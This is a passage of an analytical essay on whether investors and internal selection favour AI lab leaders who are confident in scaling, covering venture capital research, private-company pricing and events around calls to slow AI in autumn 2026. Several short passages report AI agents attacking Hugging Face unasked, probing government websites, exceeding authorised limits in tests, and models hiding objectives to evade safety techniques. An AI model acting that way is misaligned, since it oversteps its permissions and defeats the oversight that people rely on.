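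Van den Steen gave another argument in a 2005 paper on managerial vision, meaning a manager's strong belief about the right course for the firm. Suppose a lab could build its next model by method A or method B, and an engineer must decide now which to prepare for. Her work is wasted if the manager later picks the other one. If the manager thinks the methods are equally good, she has an even chance of guessing wrong and may not try hard at either. If everyone knows that the manager is convinced of A, she can work on A and expect the lab to use it. People who already favour A will also prefer to work there, so the staff come to agree without anyone persuading them. An owner who puts the odds at 55 to 45 in favour of A might therefore do better with a manager who puts them at 95 to 5 than with one who shares the owner's doubts. But if B is the better method, the manager's conviction hurts the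 lab.

Believers also accept riskier pay. Suppose a founder's shares will be worth $100 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor who thinks the chance of success is 5 per cent values them at $5 million, while a founder who thinks it is 20 per cent values them at $20 million and may take them in place of a salary that a more sceptical person would insist on.

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors and spreads it over many young companies, most of which will disappoint. It can lose only what it puts into each company, while one success can return the money many times over. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 1.5 times the investment, and a bold plan has a 4 per cent chance of returning 50 times and otherwise returns nothing. Across a hundred companies, the bold plan returns twice the money on average, so the investor prefers it. But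 the founder has only one company, and the bold plan gives her a 96 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. She might well choose the cautious plan if she agreed with the investor about the odds, but if she thinks the bold plan has a 30 per cent chance of success, she will choose it, as the investor wants.

If AI is as dangerous as some of its builders say, a lab could cause a catastrophe. Its investors would lose only their investment, and everyone else would bear the rest of the harm. Nobody collects a return after human extinction, so an investor who thinks only about money can ignore that possibility when valuing the shares. Such an investor has little reason to care whether a founder puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 20 per cent, as long as the estimate doesn't change how the founder runs the company. The reasons for wanting a believer are mostly reasons for wanting someone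 confident in the company and, in AI, in scaling. They give an investor no reason to prefer founders who are optimistic about safety, except where worry might lead a founder to stop.

### What investors respond to

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that they regard the management team as somewhat more important than the product, the technology or other features of the business. An earlier working-paper version reports results from a survey that ran from November 2015 to March 2016. The team was an important factor for 95 per cent of firms and the most important one for 47 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for all the business factors together.

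The researchers also asked which qualities matter most in a team. The table gives the percentage of investors who named each one.

| Quality | All | IT specialists | Healthcare specialists | California | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 67 | 68 | 59 | 72 | 68 |
| Industry experience | 60 | 55 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| Passion | 54 | 60 | 42 | 58 | 48 |
| Entrepreneurial experience | 50 | 49 | 55 | 46 | 55 |
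| Teamwork | 50 | 48 | 49 | 47 | 52 |

Passion matters more to IT specialists and Californians, who resemble the early investors in AI labs more closely than healthcare specialists do. But both groups named ability more often than passion, and investors outside the United States named passion as often as the Californians did. Ilya Strebulaev, one of the researchers, told founders in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that they have to show both passion and capability. Passion is also a rough proxy for belief, since someone can be passionate about running a company while privately unsure of its product.

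Investors may not describe their reasons accurately. In the working paper, 44 per cent of venture capitalists said they often make gut decisions, and only about one in ten analysed their past investments quantitatively. They reported that just 28 per cent of the companies they back meet their own projections. Venture capitalists are therefore used to backing people who expect too much, and most have no systematic way to check whether the people they found most convincing did better.

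Much of the selection happens before a founder presents anything to a firm's partners. In the survey, about 31 per cent of deals came through the investors' professional networks, 20 per cent from other investors and 8 per cent from companies already in the portfolio. Only 10 per cent began with an approach from the company's own management. For each investment they made, firms considered about 100 companies, met the management of 28, discussed 10 among the partners, investigated about 5 and made 1.7 offers. Even a slight preference could compound over these stages. If founders with a certain belief were 10 per cent more likely than others to get through each of the five steps from first consideration to closed deal, they would be 61 per cent more likely to receive funding (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Nobody asked the investors about founders' beliefs, so we can't tell from the survey whether any such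 preference exists.

*Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports an experiment on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors, that doesn't rely on investors' own explanations. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2013, the researchers sent 16,981 emails about 21 real start-ups to 4,494 investors. Each email described the company's idea and could also cover the founders' background, the company's traction (such as its revenue or number of users) and its existing investors. AngelList normally included each of these items only if it was impressive enough. The researchers randomly left out some that qualified, so different investors saw different versions of an email about the same company.

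According to the 2014 draft by Bernstein and colleagues, investors clicked for more information in 16.5 per cent of the emails they opened. Information about the team raised this by 2.2 percentage points. Information about traction raised it by 1.6 points and information about existing investors by 1.0, but neither effect was statistically significant. The estimates for team and traction are only 0.6 points apart, so the contrast between them is weaker than the difference in significance suggests. The more persuasive evidence is that investors with a record of past investments responded only to information about the team, while those with no previous investments responded to all three kinds.

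"Team" in this experiment meant the founders' credentials. AngelList showed the item if, for example, they had studied at Stanford, Harvard or MIT, or had worked at Google or PayPal. This supports the view that investors choose ability, or at least the usual signs of it, but investors may also infer something about belief from credentials. *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman, 2015), an article for Stanford's business school, reports Bernstein's explanation that people from top schools have many other options, so their decision to pursue an idea suggests that it is a good one. On this account, investors treat a founder's willingness to give up those options as evidence of an informed belief in the project. Bernstein doubted that this was the whole explanation, because investors who specialised in a start-up's field, and could judge the idea for themselves, responded to the team just as strongly as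 others did. Presumably they cared whether the founders could carry out the idea.

Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009) most directly challenged the idea that investors reward conviction. In both a laboratory experiment and a field study, preparedness improved a founder's chances of a decision to fund, but passion, as venture capitalists perceived it, did not. A study of televised pitches, described by VCU News (2012), also found that well-prepared entrepreneurs raised more money. Researchers at Georgia Tech interviewed investors and ran an experiment with crowdfunding platforms. They concluded that investors distrust displays of enthusiasm, and that expertise and competence do more to win funding.

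These findings are weaker evidence against conviction than against showmanship. Chen and colleagues defined passion as an intense feeling that also affects how people think and act, and Cardon and colleagues treat preparedness as the thinking part of passion. A founder who has spent three years working out a plan she believes in will probably look well prepared, even if she never raises her voice. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who each left OpenAI and founded a lab, are not known for theatrical pitches.

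Other studies suggest manner does matter. Chia-Jung Tsay gave investors different kinds of recordings of pitch competitions and asked them to guess who had won. Those who saw silent video guessed best, and *The Key to Attracting Venture Capitalists*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, presents this as evidence that passion attracts investment. But silent video also shows age, looks and nerves, so passion is only one of the things viewers could have noticed.

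Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, used machine learning to score the faces, voices and words in full videos of start-up pitches. Passionate and warm pitches were more likely to win funding, but among funded start-ups, those with more positive pitches later did worse. VoxEU's *Persuading investors* favours the explanation that investors are too reluctant to back less positive founders, and so fund only the most promising of them. In a separate experiment, Hu and Ma found that delivery works mainly by leading investors to form inaccurate beliefs.

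This is some of the best evidence that investors select on the appearance of belief, and it casts some doubt on the premise that the selected leaders are sincere. Sincere believers may find it easier to appear convinced, but a good actor would pass the same test, and the investors in these videos had no way to tell the two apart.

None of these studies measured what founders believed about the risks of AI, or whether investors cared. They also concern much smaller investments than those in leading AI companies. The typical company in the AngelList experiment was trying to raise about $1.3 million, a small enough sum for an investor to risk on a first impression. Together, the studies make it likely that investors look mainly for ability and preparation and give some weight to enthusiasm. They don't show whether an able, well-prepared founder would lose funding for having doubts about AI.

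### How the investors are selected

The investors who fund a company are not typical investors either. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that, when people disagree about what a company is worth and pessimists cannot easily bet against it, the most optimistic investors set the price. Betting against a company usually means short selling, which is borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. This is seldom possible with a private company. Someone who thinks a private AI lab is worth half its valuation can only decline to invest, which doesn't affect the price if enough optimists remain.

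Suppose a thousand investors each have $10 million to put into a lab. Their estimates of its value are normally distributed around an average of $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $3 billion. To raise $1 billion, the lab needs only the hundred most optimistic investors, and the least optimistic of that hundred thinks it is worth about $13.8 billion. The lab can sell its shares at that valuation, even though the average investor thinks it is nearly 40 per cent too high. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the valuation could reach $17.7 billion. More uncertainty about a technology can therefore raise the price of the companies developing it.

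How far this goes depends on how much money a lab needs. In the same example, a lab raising $3 billion would need 300 investors, and its valuation would fall to about $11.6 billion. Labs that need tens of billions have to persuade investors who are less optimistic about them than their first backers were. This may be partly why OpenAI had to lower both its target and its valuation in late 2026. A public listing such as Anthropic's changes the situation again because pessimists can sell the shares short.

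Miller assumed that investors act on their own estimates. An investor who corrected for the winner's curse would bid less. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1987 that, if everyone allows for the missing pessimists, a ban on short selling need not make prices too high on average and mainly slows the arrival of bad news. Miller's effect therefore depends on at least some investors failing to make the correction.

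Professional investors may know that prices are too high and buy anyway. In the working paper of the venture capital survey, 91 per cent of respondents thought that unicorns, private companies valued at more than $1 billion, were overvalued, as did 92 per cent of those who had invested in one. Some of these investors had no doubt bought their shares when the company was cheap, or thought their own unicorn was an exception. Others may have expected to sell to someone more optimistic. Their contracts also usually gave them some protection, such as the right to get their investment back before ordinary shareholders received anything. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that any particular investor believes in a company's future, and even weaker evidence of what that investor thinks AI will do to the world.

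Optimism among investors can also change the economy in which people later judge it. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, sets out a model of this. Investors start out expecting an extra return on AI-related capital that does not actually exist. They are not being foolish, because the technology is new and the early results are noisy, and they revise their estimate as evidence comes in. In the meantime their optimism raises the market value of capital relative to the cost of replacing it, a ratio that economists call q. Capital then grows at the rate

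ψ log q − δ

where δ is the rate at which it wears out and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices.

Building more AI capital shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more as they grow richer. Their saving eventually lowers the interest rate to ρ/(1 + θW), where W is the owners' wealth, θ is how strongly they want to accumulate it, and ρ is the rate that would apply without that desire. If ρ is 6 per cent, raising θW from 0.5 to 1 lowers the interest rate from 4 to 3 per cent. A lower rate makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping. The economy can therefore settle at a low level of capital or at a high one, with a threshold in between.

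If investors discover their mistake before the economy crosses the threshold, the economy falls back to the low level. If they discover it afterwards, valuations fall but the data centres remain, and wages end up higher than at the start even though workers receive a smaller share of total income. Investors who priced everything correctly would never have made these investments, and those who do make them bear the losses when prices correct.

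All investors in this model hold the same belief, so none is selected over another. Miller's argument suggests that such a boom could start with only a minority of optimists, if they had enough money to pay for it. After the boom, the data centres left behind could make the optimists' judgement look better than it was. The model is theoretical, so it shows that such a boom is possible, not that one is under way. Caballero circulated it as a working paper without peer review.

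### Which beliefs have found money in AI

Investors' largest bets on well-known AI researchers have gone to founders who seem to disagree with one another, which suggests that investors don't select strictly for one set of beliefs.

| Organisation | What its founders believe | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at first | AI may be catastrophic, so careful people should work at the frontier | $124 million (May 2021), $580 million (April 2022) |
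| Anthropic, later | The same | $450 million (May 2023), $30 billion (February 2026), among other rounds |
| Safe Superintelligence | A lab should build safe superintelligence directly, without selling other products on the way | $1 billion (September 2024), $2 billion (April 2025) |
| AMI Labs | Language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | $1.03 billion (March 2026) |
| LawZero | AI that pursues goals of its own is dangerous, so people should build AI that only explains and predicts | About $30 million in donations (June 2025) |

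Anthropic's earliest investors chose it partly because its founders worried about the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding work on extinction risks, led the first round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to AI safety research, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time, led the second round. He supported effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. The venture firm Spark Capital led the third round, joined by Google and Salesforce. Amazon invested later in 2023, and by 2026 a Singaporean state fund was co-leading a round.

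Anthropic's founders stayed the same while their funders changed from people worried about AI to people who mainly wanted a return or a supplier. A selection explanation has to account for both groups. The worried investors chose Anthropic when it was weakest and could most easily have failed, so selection may partly explain its leaders' alarm about AI. The later investors evidently accepted that alarm in a company that was growing fast. A founder who feared AI and refused to scale it would have suited only the first group, and might have run out of money in 2023.

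Safe Superintelligence is a stronger test because it had no revenue to outweigh investors' doubts. When Sutskever and his two co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors valued it at about $5 billion within three months and at $32 billion the following April, when it still had nothing to sell. They were willing to fund a founder who put safety in the company's name and told them to expect no early income. But he was also promising an extremely valuable product, and he had helped create the technology that other AI companies were selling. Investors had already put in their money when Sutskever said in November 2025 that the age of simply scaling up was giving way to an age of research.

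Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with most of the field about how to build more capable AI. He thinks that models which learn by predicting text will never understand the physical world well enough, and his company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models" that learn from video and other sensor data. He also dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. He raised a billion dollars even though his beliefs are not growth-compatible by the definition used here, which requires confidence in scaling the present kind of model.

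LeCun's success in raising money for AMI Labs is evidence against the claim that investors reject anyone who doubts language models. It is weaker evidence about who leads the frontier labs, because AMI Labs isn't trying to outspend them on those models. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end won't ask for $30 billion to train a bigger one, so investors can fund sceptics freely without one ever running a frontier lab.

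The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs. Their founders contradict one another about AI, so Nvidia cannot have chosen all three for sharing its view, but all three companies need chips. Venture funds that want to diversify also have reason to back founders who disagree, because if one is wrong another may be right. These founders all have outstanding scientific reputations, which fits the view that investors choose ability. A little-known founder with unusual beliefs might find it much harder to raise money, but we cannot tell from the names in the table.

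They also share the intention to build something extremely capable. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has comparable standing but a different aim. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025, works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world rather than act in it, and to check the behaviour of other AI systems. Its initial funding was about one-hundredth of what Safe Superintelligence had raised by then. The gap is weak evidence of investors' preferences, because Bengio chose a non-profit to keep commercial pressure out and so did not offer them shares. Some people supported both kinds of project. Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first round, donated to LawZero, as did a philanthropic organisation set up by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had put his own money into that round.

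The view that nobody should build superhuman AI has attracted donations but no comparable commercial investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has always relied on donations. Investors may leave the view unfunded even if they don't dislike it, because a campaign to stop an industry gives them nothing to invest in. People with similar views have occasionally raised commercial money for other plans. Connor Leahy, who went on to campaign for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, founded the London company Conjecture in 2022 with backing from technology investors, but it never became a frontier lab.

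Investors have accepted promises to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, said that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Microsoft invested $1 billion the next year. The promise required nothing of OpenAI at the time, because no such project was close, so we can't tell from the investment whether Microsoft would have backed a leader who was likely to keep the promise.

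## How investors responded when AI leaders asked for slower progress in 2026

In autumn 2026 the heads of several frontier labs called for slower progress while Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to raise very large sums. If investors penalize leaders who want to slow down, the effect should have been visible during those months.

### Amodei's essay and the September sell-off

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on Saturday 12 September, argues that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

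His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated version would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An investor who read the essay closely would have found few proposals that would cost Anthropic money without also costing its rivals money.

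Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

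Share prices fell on Monday 14 September, the next trading day. etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, gives the closing figures for Japan and South Korea in *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on the day |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.72% |
| Kioxia, a maker of memory chips | −6.37% |
| SK Hynix, a maker of memory chips | −6.35% |
| Kospi, the main South Korean index | −3.26% |
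| Nikkei 225, the main Japanese index | −0.81% |

Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) also linked SoftBank's fall to the calls for a slowdown. International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reported that the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell lost roughly 5 to 6 per cent in early American trading, while the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose. Slower progress would give software companies more time before AI could replace their products. The split suggests some investors took the calls seriously, since a general sell-off of technology shares would probably have hurt both groups.

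SoftBank's shares had another reason to fall. The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026) puts its stake in OpenAI at about 13 per cent, and NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%* reports that Altman had also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares that year, citing safety. A delayed listing makes it harder for SoftBank to turn its stake into cash, however fast AI develops. The drop was also SoftBank's largest in just over two months, so its shares had fallen about as far in the summer for reasons other than Amodei's remarks. Chip-heavy indices in South Korea and Taiwan had gained about 60 per cent since January, so their owners had profits to take.

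The day's prices are also better evidence about suppliers than about labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both private and nobody could see how the essay had affected their value. The labs' interests may differ from those of their chip suppliers. If all the labs slow down together, each can spend less on computing power without losing customers to the others, which would help the labs and hurt the chipmakers. Investors who disliked pacing also couldn't easily move money to a frontier lab whose leader rejected it, because the heads of the main labs had spoken in favor of it on the same weekend.

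Some professional investors had expected the fall to be brief. Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026) collected their views on the Sunday in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X Management, thought that pacing would not really change spending on chips, power and infrastructure, and would give companies longer to make money from what they had already built. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, doubted that the rest of the industry would accept the current ranking of companies and slow down. Both views are reasons to hold the shares, but Leung thought a slowdown would do little damage and Tan thought it unlikely, so they imply different things about what investors would do if a lab did slow down.

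Tan's doubts soon looked reasonable. The second and third steps of the plan depended on governments, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### OpenAI's pauses and its search for money

OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic had in September. The Associated Press reported late that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when it was confident of better safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

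A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Its managers evidently didn't expect the pause to deter investors. But *Exame* reported that the round was still open on 1 December, with a lower target and a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The resistance OpenAI met when it asked for money, after it had stopped training and withheld a product, looks more like punishment than anything else that autumn. But the reported objections concerned its losses, and prices were falling across the industry. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month. OpenAI cut its asking price by about 11 per cent, a much smaller drop, although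 an asking price is not directly comparable with buyers' estimates.

Investors could also penalise caution without mentioning it. A company earns nothing from a model it shelves, so its later revenue is lower and its losses are larger. In October OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. It reported annualised revenue of $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. An investor who checked only whether OpenAI was meeting those figures would end up favouring leaders who release their models, even if the investor had no opinion about safety.

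The cost to OpenAI of postponing its listing is also hard to estimate. Altman gave safety as the reason, but OpenAI was losing so much money that it had other reasons to keep its accounts private for another year.

### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company admitted people inside it share this concern. The company also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well they followed its intentions. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

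The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus was unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which had listed in June. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI even though, by its own account, safety might not keep up.

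In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that it might act against its shareholders' financial interests. It explains on the opening pages that the law under which it is organised requires it to balance those interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, quotes a more specific warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and they could also reduce revenue.

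Mowshowitz read the document as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. But Tech Trenches found a disclosure among the risk factors that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. So Anthropic had already slowed down a little by itself, to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. A lab has an ordinary business reason to prevent theft, since a thief could run the model without paying to train it. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to sacrifice growth than a delay made only for the public's sake.

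Mowshowitz also thought that the prospectus played down how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the company's managers and bankers, who had a strong incentive to judge investors correctly, expected them to tolerate talk of catastrophe more easily than a promise to give up profits.

### The listing

Investors had more than three weeks to read these warnings before they bought shares. The table shows Anthropic's share price, from the range it first announced to the price on the morning of its next statement on pacing.

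| Date | Price per share | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | $70–78 | Announced range |
| 18 November | $83 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Close |
| 23 November | $87.64 | Close |
| 24 November | $81.91 | Close |
| 30 November | $98.85 | Early trading |

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price and increase the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that the banks managing the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. A concurrent private sale raised another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make or rent out the hardware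 that labs use, so they gain from funding a lab that buys a lot of it, regardless of its leader's views on extinction risk. Buyers were evidently also undeterred by a statement that a group of scientists signed on the eve of trading, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

Anthropic's revenue growth makes it hard to tell how investors responded to the warnings. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300 per cent higher than a year earlier. An investor who strongly disliked the warnings might still have bought shares in a company growing that fast. Analysts' views of a fair price also ranged from $92 today at Morningstar to a target of $155 in two years at Melius Research. If investors had marked the company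 down by a tenth because of its leader's beliefs, nobody could have detected it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributes the later fall in the price to doubts about profits from AI, the large number of shares on sale and the way the company and its bankers had allocated them, with a large portion going to existing backers. The fall therefore doesn't look like a delayed reaction to the warnings. The allocation matters for a selection explanation because existing backers had already decided, some of them years before, that they could accept Amodei's views, so part of the demand in November came from people whom earlier rounds had selected.

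Analysts who recommended the shares based their arguments on continued growth, which left little room for a long slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* reports that Oppenheimer forecast revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028, about four times the annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026. Wedbush, another broker, had little doubt that AI would keep developing and said the genie was out of the bottle.

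### A delay by a listed company

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei published a second essay. It is a better test of investors' response than the first because Anthropic by then had a share price and had taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the essay shortly before American markets opened.

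In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described voluntary measures and proposed laws for the whole industry. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safeguards by then. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that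 its shares were up about 8 per cent that morning.

The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, or even that they didn't mind it. MSCI, a company that compiles share indices, was adding Anthropic to its global indices at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy. The share price had also risen by about 12 per cent between its low close on 24 November and the last close before the essay, which shows roughly how much it moved without news about pacing. And Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus, so any investors who disliked it should have allowed for most of it in the price they paid at the listing.

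Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November because Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. Adobe and Workday had risen in September, when investors thought slower AI might spare them. Both should have risen again if investors had seen the second essay mainly as news of a slowdown. Those who sold seem to have paid more attention to what Claude could already do.

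Critics thought the measures too small to count as slowing down. Amodei himself recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, more than four times the 14 days Anthropic adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after reading the second he changed the 50 to 85. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so outsiders cannot check whether the delay happened.

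Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The largest recent example is probably Mythos, a model it held back from February to June. He said in October that this delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay was longer than the one in November, but revenue grew fourteenfold in the same half-year, so investors had little reason to object. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

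### Three readings

These events have at least three possible explanations. Investors may not select against worried leaders. They may accept such leaders only as long as the worry doesn't reduce growth. Or they may not have believed that a serious slowdown would happen, in which case their response that autumn is weak evidence of how they would treat a leader they expected to cause one.

There is fairly good evidence that investors tolerate worry. Amodei warned of catastrophe in essays and in a legal document, and then sold more shares at a higher price than planned. This counts against any claim that only cheerful leaders can raise money. But it concerns only what a leader says and believes, and doesn't show whether investors would tolerate a leader who acted on the worry at great cost. Amodei has not asked them to. He still thinks that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable and that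 AI can be built safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The evidence fits the view that investors accept AI leaders' worry as long as growth continues. Buyers knew of a delay of about a month at a company whose revenue was multiplying. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A lab improving at that rate can wait six weeks and still be well ahead of where it would have been without AI's help.

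Disbelief would explain much of the same evidence. It is hard to separate from confidence in growth because share prices combine the two. When news makes a slowdown seem more likely, a share should fall by roughly

change in the probability of a slowdown × loss in value if it happens

How far share prices fall depends on both how much more likely investors think a slowdown has become and how much damage they expect it to do. A chipmaker's shares should fall by 3 per cent if investors come to think a slowdown 10 percentage points more likely and expect it to take 30 per cent off the company's value. They should fall by the same amount if investors think it 30 points more likely and expect it to take off only 10 per cent. If the shares barely move, investors may doubt the slowdown or may think it harmless. The September falls make it unlikely that investors completely disbelieved in a slowdown,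 at least those who sold chip shares that Monday, but we can't tell from the falls how likely they thought it was.

Analysts' forecasts could help separate the two factors. If analysts had responded to the essays by forecasting later and weaker models but the same revenue, that would suggest they believed in the slowdown and thought growth would survive it. If they had changed neither forecast, it would be more likely that they didn't believe in the slowdown. It would be more direct to survey investors about how likely they thought a slowdown was and how it would affect a lab's value.

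Testing whether investors select against leaders who actually slow down would require a lab to do so alone, for long enough to lose customers, and in a way that outsiders could verify. If Anthropic extended its delay well beyond January while a rival released a better model, its shares would presumably fall because it would earn less. It would be more informative to see whether Anthropic could still raise money on terms that matched its lower revenue, or whether investors moved to the rival and stayed there. The founders' voting control would protect their jobs in the meantime, but they would still need money to pay for the computing power they have ordered. Even this would be a single case, and nearly all the evidence so far comes from two companies over a few months in a falling market.

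## Who stays, rises and leaves at the top of AI labs

Selection can continue inside a lab long after investors have funded it. Researchers decide whether to apply, managers decide whom to hire and promote, and some people resign. If people with growth-compatible beliefs are more likely to join, rise and stay, leaders' opinions will become more uniform even if no investor asks about their beliefs.

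The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the best-known account of this process in the 1980s. People prefer to join organisations whose members resemble them (attraction), organisations prefer to hire people like their existing members (selection), and those who don't fit tend to leave (attrition). According to Jackson, Brett and colleagues, Schneider offered this account to counter the habit of explaining everything at work by technology, structure and environment. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote his claim that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". On this view, a lab is bold or cautious mainly because of who works there, and its founders matter most because they start the cycle.

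Small differences in how often people leave can gradually change the mix of views among a lab's senior staff. Suppose 40 of 100 senior staff think the lab is moving too fast. Each year 25 per cent of them leave, compared with 15 per cent of the others, and nobody is replaced. After four years, about 13 of the doubters and 31 of the others remain. The doubters' share has fallen from 40 to 29 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or been dismissed.

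The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an experiment in which people received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they found more attractive. The two resulting groups differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined older data on managers, professionals and technical staff and found no relationship between similarity in personality and leaving.

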